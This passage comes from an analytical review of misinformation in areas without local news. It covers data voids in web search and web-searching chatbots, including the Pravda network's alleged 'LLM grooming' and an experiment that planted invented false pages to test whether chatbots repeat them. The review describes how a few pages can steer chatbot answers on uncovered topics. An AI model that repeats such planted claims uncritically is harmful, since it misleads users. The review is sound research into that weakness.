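The think tank also monitored local groups before two parliamentary by-elections in 2026. In Gorton and Denton, it found a higher rate of misinformation than in areas without an election. O Regan's examples include invented quotations from the Reform UK candidate, Matthew Goodwin, and a claim that the Green candidate, Hannah Spencer, lived in a "massive house". People illustrated the claim about Spencer with AI-generated images.

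Press reports of the results from the second by-election, in Makerfield, seem to conflict. The Independent's *Experts issue warning as Facebook misinformation quadruples ahead of crucial Makerfield by-election* (2026) gives a rise from 0.3% to 5.7%, which is a 19-fold increase rather than the fourfold one in its headline. According to About Manchester's *Fake news is surging in local Ashton in Makerfield Facebook groups*, misinformation quadrupled "as a share of news posts" and one in six news items was false.

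Both reports could be right if The Independent's percentages refer to all posts. If the false share of news posts quadrupled to one in six (about 17%), it started at about 4%. Dividing The Independent's percentage by the false share of news posts at the same point then gives the proportion of posts that were news.

| Makerfield Facebook groups | Before the campaign | During the campaign | Change |
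|---|---|---|---|
| False posts as a share of all posts | 0.3% | 5.7% | 19 times |
| False posts as a share of news posts | about 4% | about 17% | 4 times |
| News posts as a share of all posts (implied) | about 7% | about 34% | nearly 5 times |

People in local groups plausibly share about five times as much news during a closely watched by-election. If so, the 19-fold rise occurred both because members posted far more news of every kind and because a larger proportion of it was false.

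Almost all the misinformation in the Makerfield groups attacked Labour or favoured Reform UK, and much of it concerned the Labour politician Andy Burnham. One false story was that the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, was banning tumble dryers. The rates cover all falsehoods, whether or not AI generated them, so they do not measure how much AI contributed.

The rise in Makerfield also happened in one place over a short time, so the loss of a newspaper is unlikely to have caused it. The election is a better explanation, and it fits Allport and Postman's idea that rumour increases with the importance of the subject. Researchers would need to compare by-elections in places with strong and weak local news to learn whether local news limits such a rise.

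### What people use when they have no local paper

Interviews and surveys help explain why browsing records and social media posts can give different results. For *Local News* (2022), researchers led by Steven Barclay of City, University of London held focus groups and interviews in seven British communities, including Whitby, Corby and Barrow-in-Furness. They found that social media had become the main source of local news and information. *UK towns have become news deserts* (Lines, 2022) reports that participants also described social media as a source of misinformation and local division, and no longer saw newspapers as "community glue".

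These are people's impressions, and the researchers did not check how much of what participants read was false. Barclay and Townend (2024) followed up in *Local news as political institution and the repercussions of news deserts* by asking how far online communities can take over a local newspaper's institutional role. They argue that the decline of that role has serious consequences for democracy. Members of a Facebook group may quickly share that a road is closed, for example, but none of them has a duty to attend council meetings.

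The American survey by Medill and the polling firm Qualtrics, whose respondents in deserts seemed satisfied with their substitutes, also asked what those substitutes were. Among people in deserts who followed the news every day, 51% got local news from non-journalistic sources such as social media groups, influencers, friends and family, as beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media* reports. MediaPost's *Starved For News* lists the most common sources, of which respondents could evidently name several:

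| Source of local news in news deserts | Daily news followers who use it |
|---|---|
| Social media groups or pages | 42% |
| Local television | 41% |
| Search engines | 35% |
| Family and friends | 33% |
| Influencers | 30% |
| Local radio, or podcasts about local news | 25% |

Television and radio appear in the table because stations based elsewhere still broadcast into these counties. By Metzger's count, public broadcasters alone reach 82% of news deserts. People in a news desert can therefore still have a trusted source of regional news. That may be enough to refute a false story about a wildfire or the state governor, but not one about the town council. Comparisons between counties with and without a local source will understate what people would lose if the broadcasters disappeared too.

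Browsing records are worst at measuring social media groups and pages, the most common source in the table. Hundreds of people can see a group member's invented story or AI-generated picture without visiting a low-quality website. Greene and colleagues would have recorded none of this exposure, but Gollings and O Regan studied such posts directly.

### How both findings could be true

The American and British findings are compatible if a lack of local news changes what people see on social media but not which websites they visit. After a local paper closes, its readers might start to rely on the town's Facebook group without seeking out conspiracy websites. Their exposure to false posts would then rise while their visits to low-quality websites stayed the same.

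The gap could also have opened between 2021 and 2026. AI has made it much easier to invent a quotation, a photograph or a whole article about a small place, but this might have increased misinformation everywhere by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. Neither study can show whether the gap changed, because Greene and colleagues have data only from 2021, and the British researchers had no equivalent figure from before generative AI.

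The American researchers looked at whole counties without a newspaper, while the British researchers looked for areas with no recognised local media of any kind, which may be a more severe shortage. Greene and colleagues recommended repeating their work outside the United States.

The American result is strong evidence about website visits, because it covers millions of users and adjusts for many differences between counties. The British result is more relevant to AI-generated disinformation in 2026, because it is recent and covers the posts and pictures that people now share. But it is weaker evidence that missing news caused the difference, because the choice of areas and the way of counting could easily affect a ratio. Together, the two results make it unlikely that people in news deserts simply switch to unreliable news sites, and plausible that they see more false posts in their local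 groups.

Even if the share of false posts triples, their number may remain small. If the share in an ordinary month rose from 0.3%, as in Makerfield before the campaign, to 0.9%, a member who read 1,000 posts would see nine false ones instead of three. The effect of the six extra posts would depend on how persuasive they are and whether anyone corrects them.

### Where belief is still missing

The American and British studies cover the column of the reservoir claim's two-by-two table in which falsehoods circulate, both with and without a local source, but they measure exposure rather than belief. The American study found no sign that missing local news increases exposure through websites, while the British one suggests that it may do so in local groups. Nobody has measured whether people in news deserts find the same false claim more persuasive. Greene and colleagues suggest that local papers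 may matter because they balance other sources. If so, people without a local paper could be more misinformed even if they visited just as many low-quality sites.

Earlier research that Greene and colleagues cite has linked the loss of newspapers to lower political knowledge. People in news deserts may therefore be wrong about local politics more often than people elsewhere, even before any disinformation reaches them.

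The closures of 2026 offer a better comparison than any of these studies could make. In June, Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen newspapers in Illinois. When one company closes papers in many towns at once, the cause is more likely to be the company's finances than a sudden change in what each town's residents read or believe. Researchers could compare those towns with similar ones nearby whose papers survived. But they would need to know what people believed before June, which a survey started afterwards can't measure.

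Researchers could begin surveying residents before a local news source closes. Metzger identified 249 counties that have one local news source and a greater than 40% chance of losing it within ten years. If the forecast is right, about 100 or more of them will become news deserts, or roughly ten a year. Surveys that began now in all 249 counties could measure belief in the same kinds of false claim before and after each closure, and the counties that kept their source would serve as the comparison group.

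## Search engines when reliable pages are scarce

People in a town without a newspaper can still use a search engine to check a rumor, such as a claim that the council has sold the local reservoir. But if no reporter has covered the subject and a few anonymous websites have, those websites may fill the results.

### How weak pages reach the top

A search engine ranks pages by estimating how likely each one is to satisfy the person searching. Golebiewski and boyd explain that the estimate draws on a page's title and text, the wording of links to it, the behaviour of earlier users and sometimes the searcher's location. Search engines have plenty of this information for a search such as "basketball", but much less for "underwater basket weaving", because few people write about that topic or search for it.

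Search engines rank pages against each other, so a poor page can come first if the alternatives are worse. Suppose a search engine gives a misleading page a score of 30 out of 100. It would drop to the second page of results, which few people open, if a dozen news reports scored 60 or more, but it would come first if the only other matches were automatically generated pages that scored 20. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines in the late 2010s never indicated to users that there was not enough information, because their designers had built them to return something.

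An established site can outrank manipulators even when a search term has few reliable pages. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest to reach first place on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not appeared on the web. Specialists in search optimisation produced many pages, but the blogger Anil Dash beat them with a single post because his blog was well established and many readers linked to the post. Generative AI makes it easy to produce pages but does not supply links or a reputation, so it is likely to help a manipulator most where no established site has published anything.

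### Gaps from neglect and gaps made on purpose

The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's report lists five types of data void. The first three in the table usually begin because reliable writers have not covered something, though manipulators may then exploit the gap. Manipulators create the last two themselves.

| Type | How the gap arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name before reporters have confirmed much | "Sutherland Springs" |
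| Outdated terms | Reliable writers stop using a term before the public stops searching for it | "social justice" |
| Problematic queries | Reliable sites rarely address a disturbing question in the words people type | "did the Holocaust happen?" |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin or take over a phrase, publish pages that use it, then promote it | "crisis actors" |
| Fragmented concepts | Manipulators split one subject between different wordings, each with its own set of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |

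News coverage eventually fills the voids that follow breaking news, but sometimes only after most people have stopped searching. *Filling the Data Void* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of searches and news coverage. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected the false claim that Antifa was responsible hours or even days after searches had died down, although some smaller outlets were faster. Newsweek had reported early that far-right media were spreading the claim, but search engines cut its headline short, so users saw the accusation without the words that attributed it to far-right media.

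*Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation* (boyd, 2019) describes a student who hears "social justice" in class and looks it up on YouTube. The first result is a video from PragerU, a conservative organisation, suggesting that social justice is not real. Scholars have written a great deal about social justice but have seldom made YouTube videos about it. Reliable material can therefore be scarce on one platform even when libraries have plenty of it.

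"Crisis actors" originally meant people who play victims in emergency drills. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists applied the phrase to real survivors and parents, and spent years publishing material that used it. In February 2018, CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Searches for the phrase surged, and many people found the conspiracy theorists' pages first. Other news outlets were publishing corrections by the next morning, but news coverage had also introduced the phrase to people who might otherwise never have searched for it.

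It is not always clear whether a gap comes from neglect or design. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had led to a white supremacist site. Golebiewski and boyd's 2018 edition groups the phrase with discriminatory search terms, while *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a strategic new term. Both descriptions fit, since white supremacists used the phrase and mainstream writers did not. After the murders, journalists wrote about it and the search results became more varied, but white nationalists then started promoting a similar phrase.

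### What searching does to belief

Teachers and technology companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with Americans between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day of the study, the researchers picked the most popular new articles from several groups of mainstream and low-quality sites. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Fact-checking organisations had usually not covered such recent stories, so the researchers hired six professional fact-checkers and used their most common verdict as the correct answer.

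The researchers asked some participants to look for evidence from another source before judging, and recommended searching by keyword and using the highest-quality evidence available. Participants who found nothing from a trusted source were told to look for the most relevant evidence from any source, even an untrusted one. Everyone in this group then reported their search terms and pasted a link to their best evidence.

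In the first experiment, the team randomly assigned people to search or not, and showed them articles less than 48 hours old. In the second, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The third repeated the second with new participants three to five months after the articles came out, when more corrections might have appeared. The fourth used only articles about COVID-19. In the fifth, the team again assigned people at random, required the search group to use Google, and recorded their top ten results through a browser extension.

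| Experiment | Change in "true" ratings for false articles | Change in "true" ratings for true articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random assignment | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. Months after publication | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. Random assignment, Google results recorded | +10.7 points | +15 points |

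Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment. In the first experiment, it raised the share of "true" ratings from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

But searching also increased belief in true articles, and in the first and fifth experiments this increase was larger than the one for false articles. The overall value of searching therefore depends partly on how often people look up true stories rather than false ones. Belief in true stories rose more when the stories came from low-quality sites, probably because most participants already believed the true stories from mainstream outlets.

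The results are less certain for obvious falsehoods. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, and searching had a weaker effect on articles that more of them considered false. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction, but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments they compared. Searchers may find little clear evidence about the stories that professionals find hard to judge.

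The instruction to settle for untrusted sources could have pushed participants towards unreliable pages, but the team found similar effects in another experiment that left out some of the instructions. People in the comparison groups who searched without being asked were also more likely to believe false articles, although they may have differed from non-searchers in other ways.

*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, found the opposite effect. In it, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching online, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Both sets of results can hold if searching helps when people find good corrections and harms when they find pages that repeat the falsehood.

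### The role of poor search results

The Google results recorded in Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment support that explanation. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one link to a news site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15% when they searched about true ones. Searchers were more likely than people who had not searched to believe the false article if at least one in ten of their links came from an unreliable site, but not if they saw only highly rated sites.

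The wording of a search strongly affected its results. About 9% of queries copied the false article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. This was partly because Google returned the article itself, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none that included "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had written about food shortages without using that phrase.

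The study by Aslett and colleagues comes closest to showing that scarcity changes belief. They recorded what each searcher found and then asked whether that person believed the claim, while the studies of Facebook in Canada and of American news deserts measured what people saw or clicked on.

However, the researchers randomized only whether people searched, not the quality of the results they saw. People's search terms affected their results, and those with weaker internet skills were more likely to paste in the headline. These people may also have been more trusting to begin with.

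An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose half the participants are trusting and half are cautious. Without searching, the trusting half would believe a false article 40% of the time and the cautious half 20% of the time. The group that does not search contains both kinds, so its average is 30%. Suppose also that searching raises everyone's belief by 10 percentage points, whatever the results, but only the trusting people type queries that return poor pages.

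| People who search (invented figures) | Belief without searching | Belief after searching | Compared with the group that did not search (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting people, who get poor results | 40% | 50% | 20 points higher |
| Cautious people, who get good results | 20% | 30% | no difference |

The increase seemed to occur only among people with poor search results, but the cause may have been other differences between people, such as how trusting they are, rather than the quality of the results. Aslett and colleagues made this explanation less likely by adjusting for characteristics such as age and education and comparing people who had judged the same articles, but they could not adjust for everything that makes one person more trusting than another. Also, 62% of the people who entered the search group left the experiment early, compared with 20% of the comparison group. The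 team found no meaningful differences between the people who remained in each group, but they may have differed in ways it did not measure.

The experiment also does not separate a lack of reliable pages from the presence of false ones. Someone with nine reliable results and one unreliable result counted as having poor results, even though reliable pages were not scarce. That person might have believed the article because another site seemed to confirm it. Since every participant read the articles, the experiment cannot show how many people would have believed the claims without reading them.

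### Phrases that people are told to search

People often get their search terms from someone else. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied evangelical groups in the United States, where people at church groups were told to research an upcoming tax bill themselves instead of trusting mainstream coverage. In later work with Moeller, which Guerra and colleagues also summarise, the suggested keywords included liberal corruption and deep-state conspiracies. People who found the promoted material tended to regard it as authentic because they had found it themselves, and forgot that someone had suggested the search.

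Tripodi's fieldwork helps explain how a group can lose trusted sources without any outlet closing. If members already distrust mainstream news and search for phrases that don't appear in it, they may never see its reporting. Her observations do not measure how many people changed their minds or how many would have believed the same claims without searching.

Encouraging people to search is not necessarily deceptive. Supporters of the American politician Ron Paul used the slogan "Google Ron Paul" in his 2008 presidential campaign. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) collected 1.4 million different queries from social media posts that linked to search results. They ran each query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and checked whether Google showed a warning above the results.

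### How often Google warned its users

Google has separate warning banners for results that match the query poorly, results that may be unreliable, and results that are changing quickly. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, and at least 98% of these banners were for poor matches, so warnings about reliability were very rare.

To estimate how many warnings Google had missed, Robertson and colleagues used two other measures. One was the average quality of the websites in the results, scored from 0 to 1 using existing ratings. The other was a machine-learning model they trained to recognise results like those Google had given a reliability warning.

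| Share of queries | October 2023 | March 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google warned that results might be unreliable | 0.021% | 0.015% | 0% |
| Average site quality was 0.5 or lower | 0.83% | 0.72% | 0.63% |
| The model predicted a reliability warning | 1.16% | 0.44% | 0.72% |

The measures differ on which results are bad. In October 2023, only 17.9% of the results pages with a reliability warning had an average quality of 0.5 or lower. A page's average can hide one alarming result among several good ones. But by both measures, Google appears to have warned about only a small fraction of the poor results.

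The warnings were also inconsistent. Of the 301 queries that produced a reliability warning in October 2023, 154 no longer did in March 2024, while 74 others had gained one. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 searches 73 times, roughly every four hours. Forty queries always produced the warning, 166 never did, 90 sometimes did, and five returned no results. A search for "mrna prions", which consistently returned anti-vaccine material, produced the warning 56 times out of 73.

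Google never showed a reliability warning when a query restricted the results to particular websites. Someone could therefore share a link to a Google search that showed pages only from Natural News, a site with a quality score of 0. Google does not tell users that the results are filtered this way, so people who follow the link may think they are seeing a normal range of results.

The reliability warnings stopped appearing altogether in August 2024, before that year's US election. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google discontinued them. Better results do not explain the change, because average site quality had risen only from 0.782 to 0.792 since October 2023, and many queries that had once produced a warning still returned poor sites. Even before August 2024, the absence of a warning did not mean that the results were reliable.

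### How often people meet a void

Robertson and colleagues estimated that people encounter 38.5 million data voids a day on Google by applying their model's average rate, 0.77%, to an assumed 5 billion daily searches. They acknowledge that their queries do not represent what people normally search for, but suggest that the true rate could be higher, partly because only about 0.1% of the queries contained a conspiracy-related keyword.

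The true rate could also be much lower. The researchers counted each query once, but people search for popular terms such as "YouTube" and "weather" millions of times. If most searches are for popular terms with plenty of good results, the share of searches that lead to a void will be far smaller than the share of distinct queries that do. A better estimate would require records of what ordinary users search for and see.

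Voids also appear and disappear, so a single search may miss them. EC and colleagues compared Google search trends with news archives and Wikipedia edits for several well-known cases. In every case, some mainstream coverage appeared before searches peaked, and they concluded that breaking news usually produces a mixture of accurate information and rumour, not a complete absence of reliable material. However, they had no records of the results that users saw.

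In *Data void exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024) developed measures for tracking a data void as people spread disinformation and others try to counter it, and tested them in case studies of web search. They also simulated a contest in which a disinformer and an opponent, each with limited resources, take turns adding pages to outrank each other. The measures could show how long a false account stays ahead in the rankings, but researchers would still need to know how many people searched during that time and what they came to believe.

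None of these studies directly tested the effect of losing a local newspaper. Aslett and colleagues used popular articles, and Robertson and colleagues ran all their searches from one location and did not study local differences. A closure could create voids for questions about the town council while leaving searches about vaccines unchanged. That may be why Greene and colleagues found that Americans in news deserts reached low-quality sites through search engines no more often than other people. Canada's news ban should create even fewer voids, because search engines can still find the outlets' own websites.

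The research also provides little evidence about falsehoods written by AI. Aslett and colleagues finished their experiments a year before the release of ChatGPT, so people almost certainly wrote nearly all of the articles, and the Google audit rated websites without checking who or what had written their pages. AI could make voids easier to exploit by filling many pages with the same distinctive phrase. At the invented price of 5 cents an article used earlier, 20 pages about an "engineered famine" would cost a dollar. The experiments did not vary the number of pages that seemed to confirm a story, so it is unclear how much the extra pages would increase belief in it. Search engine users can at least see when all the results come from unfamiliar sites, which is harder to notice when a chatbot combines the same pages into one answer.

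## Chatbots when reliable pages are scarce

Someone who asks a web-searching chatbot about the reservoir rumour gets a written answer rather than the list of links a search engine would give. The chatbot's language model turns the question into one or more search queries, and a search service returns matching pages. The system picks some of these to read, and may search again with different words. The model then writes a single answer based on the pages, usually with links to some of them.

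The accuracy of a chatbot's answer depends heavily on which pages its search finds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had just published. Turning off web search cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. In the main test, more than 70% of errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a page on the same subject with different details. Only about 3% occurred because it found the right page but misread it.

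A chatbot's answer can also hide how few pages it is based on. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks a chatbot whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. The supplement is a hoax, and its promoters wrote the only pages about it. The chatbot can turn those few pages into a confident paragraph with several links.

Links are a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is accurate. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. A chatbot could tell the parent that it had found only one source, and chatbots sometimes give such warnings.

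### The dispute over the Pravda network

Much of the argument about chatbots and missing coverage concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites; one of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month.

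Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) concluded in a NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, that the Moscow-based network floods the web with false articles to influence chatbots instead of human readers. This tactic is known as LLM grooming, after the large language models behind chatbots. It could work by getting the articles into the text companies use to train models, or into the search results chatbots read.

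The AI Incident Database's *Report 4853* (2025), a reprint of NewsGuard's full report, describes the test behind this conclusion. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

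The 33% figure covers every answer that repeated a claim, wherever the chatbot had found it. That is 151 of the 450 answers, but only 56 of the 450 linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some of these may still have drawn on it, since two of the ten chatbots never gave sources. But the network copies its stories from elsewhere, so the chatbots could have found the same claims on other sites. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead.

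In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that chatbots cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network mainly when reliable outlets have not covered the subject. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Only four cited the network in support of a false claim.

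### Why the two tests disagree

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how the researchers worded their questions. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited the Pravda network.

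Newer chatbots also make more errors when a question contains a false assumption. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false detail to their questions, models that had scored 88–96% scored between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The BBC had covered the events in these questions, so a false assumption can mislead a chatbot even when reliable pages exist.

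The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts.

Better coverage may also explain part of the lower figure. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report, which had come out nearly seven weeks earlier. By then, the report and the news stories about it may have given chatbots reliable pages on those claims.

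The best evidence for the data void explanation comes from comparing types of question. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study by Alyukov and colleagues, lists which questions led chatbots to cite the Pravda network.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Answers | Answers that cited the Pravda network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
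| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

No chatbot cited the network when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that many reliable outlets have refuted. Copilot cited it all eight times when the question was about Armenia.

The pattern fits the data void explanation, but it rests on very few questions. Five of the 13 questions produced all 34 citations, and two of the five narrow questions produced none. Copilot made 28 of the citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network. Repeating a question eight times shows how consistent a chatbot is, but adds little evidence about how it would answer other questions.

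Alyukov and colleagues based the narrow questions on particular Pravda stories, so these questions not only had less coverage from reliable outlets than the broad ones but also matched the wording of those stories unusually well. A chatbot might have cited the stories because nothing reliable existed or because they were the closest match. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed equally narrow questions that reliable outlets had covered.

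Missing coverage is also a better explanation for the chatbots' citations of the network than for their false answers. Gemini never cited the network, yet it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood. It may have found the claims on other sites or made up its answers. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that answers were made up, but thought this unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

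### Where the two sides agree

In a later article, Sadeghi accepts much of the data void explanation. Chatbots did well on heavily covered events such as the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which all of them except China's DeepSeek correctly attributed to Russian forces. They did worse on obscure stories. After a Russian missile strike in January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen and reported that he had died in the attack. Hardly anything else online mentioned the name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

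Flooding can fill data voids, whether or not a network's operators planned it. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day on every subject will sometimes be the only source on one of them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything. That is reasonable as an argument about intent, but chatbots can end up citing the network either way.

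Publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects should help if Alyukov and colleagues are right. But if NewsGuard is right that repetition across many sites is what matters, those pages might have to compete with a large number of false ones. In either case, blocking the network's sites would do little if chatbots can find the same claims elsewhere.

Developers can keep the network out of a model's training data by filtering out its web addresses, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did. But that does not affect what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. The network's stories can also reach a chatbot through a more respectable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used the network's sites as sources.

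The companies have since replaced the models that both groups tested in early 2025, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how often chatbots repeat such claims now.

### An experiment with invented claims

Guerra and colleagues avoided some of these problems by making up the claims themselves. They wrote 56 harmless falsehoods, such as a reason why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow were painted red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers. Afterwards they took the pages down.

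The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers. None of the 15 pages that were hard for search engines to find appeared, while the rate for the other 41 was 42.3%. A single page can therefore be enough to reach a chatbot's answers when nothing else exists on the topic, without anything like the Pravda network's millions of articles.

The researchers also checked whether the chatbots warned users, for example by describing a claim as unverified. Only 40 (26.8%) of the 149 answers that used a page's content carried any warning. The other 109 are about 22% of all 504 answers. That is a better estimate than the 31% figure for how often a user would have read the false claim without a warning.

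| Tone of the question | Answers in which the page appeared | Answers using the page's content that carried a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% |

Sceptical users got more warnings, but the false page appeared in their answers almost as often. The differences in how often it appeared were not statistically significant, either between tones or between the three chatbots. Guerra and colleagues could rule out large effects of tone or model, but not small ones. The wording of the question seemed to matter somewhat more. When they added phrases from the page to the neutral questions, the rate at which the page appeared rose from 29–32% to 38–39%, depending on the chatbot. The phrase "engineered famine" had a similar effect in Google searches.

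The experiment shows that false pages can get into a chatbot's answers when reliable coverage is missing. It does not show that this happens more often than when reliable coverage exists, because the researchers tested no claims that had reliable coverage. The experiment therefore fills only one cell of the reservoir table, where the falsehood circulates and the trusted source is absent. The researchers also measured what the chatbot wrote, not what anyone believed.

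One apparent exception is a claim that the researchers tied to the heavily reported case of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Its page appeared in only 11.1% of answers (one of nine). A claim about a new plastic, tied to a meeting of the International Renewable Energy Agency, appeared no more often, although far fewer people follow that meeting. A claim about a hair tool at CES, one of the world's largest technology shows, appeared in 88.9% of answers.

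Reporters had written a lot about Epstein and about CES, but nobody had written about the invented claims. A chatbot that finds hundreds of articles about an event may still find only one page about a particular falsehood. A town can have plenty of news coverage without any article that says whether the council sold the reservoir.

Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison must keep the subject constant, and that planting falsehoods on well-covered subjects such as vaccines could do harm. Using harmless invented claims would avoid much of that risk. Researchers could publish a false page about each claim and ask a news organisation to publish accurate articles about a randomly chosen half. If the false page appeared without a warning in 22% of chatbot answers about the claims with no article, and in 5% (an invented figure) of answers about the others, the accurate articles would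 have reduced such answers by about three quarters.

### Audits on widely covered subjects

Ordinary users mostly ask about real subjects, on which reliable pages usually exist. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The questions were broad, so the result agrees with Alyukov and colleagues' finding that broad questions did not lead to the network.

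Chatbots again cited such sources more often when the question was biased. They did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that suggested an opinion, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. A chatbot can cite RT without presenting its claims as true, so these percentages do not measure how often chatbots repeated falsehoods.

The test offers little support for the idea that missing coverage is the main cause. Peace talks and war crimes in Ukraine are among the most heavily reported subjects in the world, yet Russian state sources appeared in about one in nine answers to even neutral questions about the war. The rate varied by subject, from nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment to a much lower share of those about refugees. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids could explain the variation. But nobody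 measured how much reliable coverage each subject had, and the questions were not equivalent. One asked for examples of Ukraine forcing men into the army, and another asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

Chatbots also cite a good deal of AI-generated text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through a tool that detects AI-generated text. The tool classified about 16% of the pages it could check as AI-generated.

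| Chatbot | Cited sources classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true figure may be higher. In a trial, the tool missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and wrongly flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-generated.

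Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that chatbots may turn to AI-generated pages when authoritative ones are unavailable, but they did not compare questions with more and less reliable coverage. AI-generated pages can be accurate, and the study did not check whether these were. Some of its results still point to a risk, because few of the 25 most cited sites were news outlets and the chatbots cited 59% of all sites only once. A chatbot that draws on thousands of little-known sites gives its users few names they can recognise. In NewsGuard's July 2024 audit, chatbots mistook Russian propaganda sites called the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" for local papers.

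### Languages with less to find

Comparing languages is one way to test whether scarcity matters, because some have far fewer reliable pages than others. All six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi, answering 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

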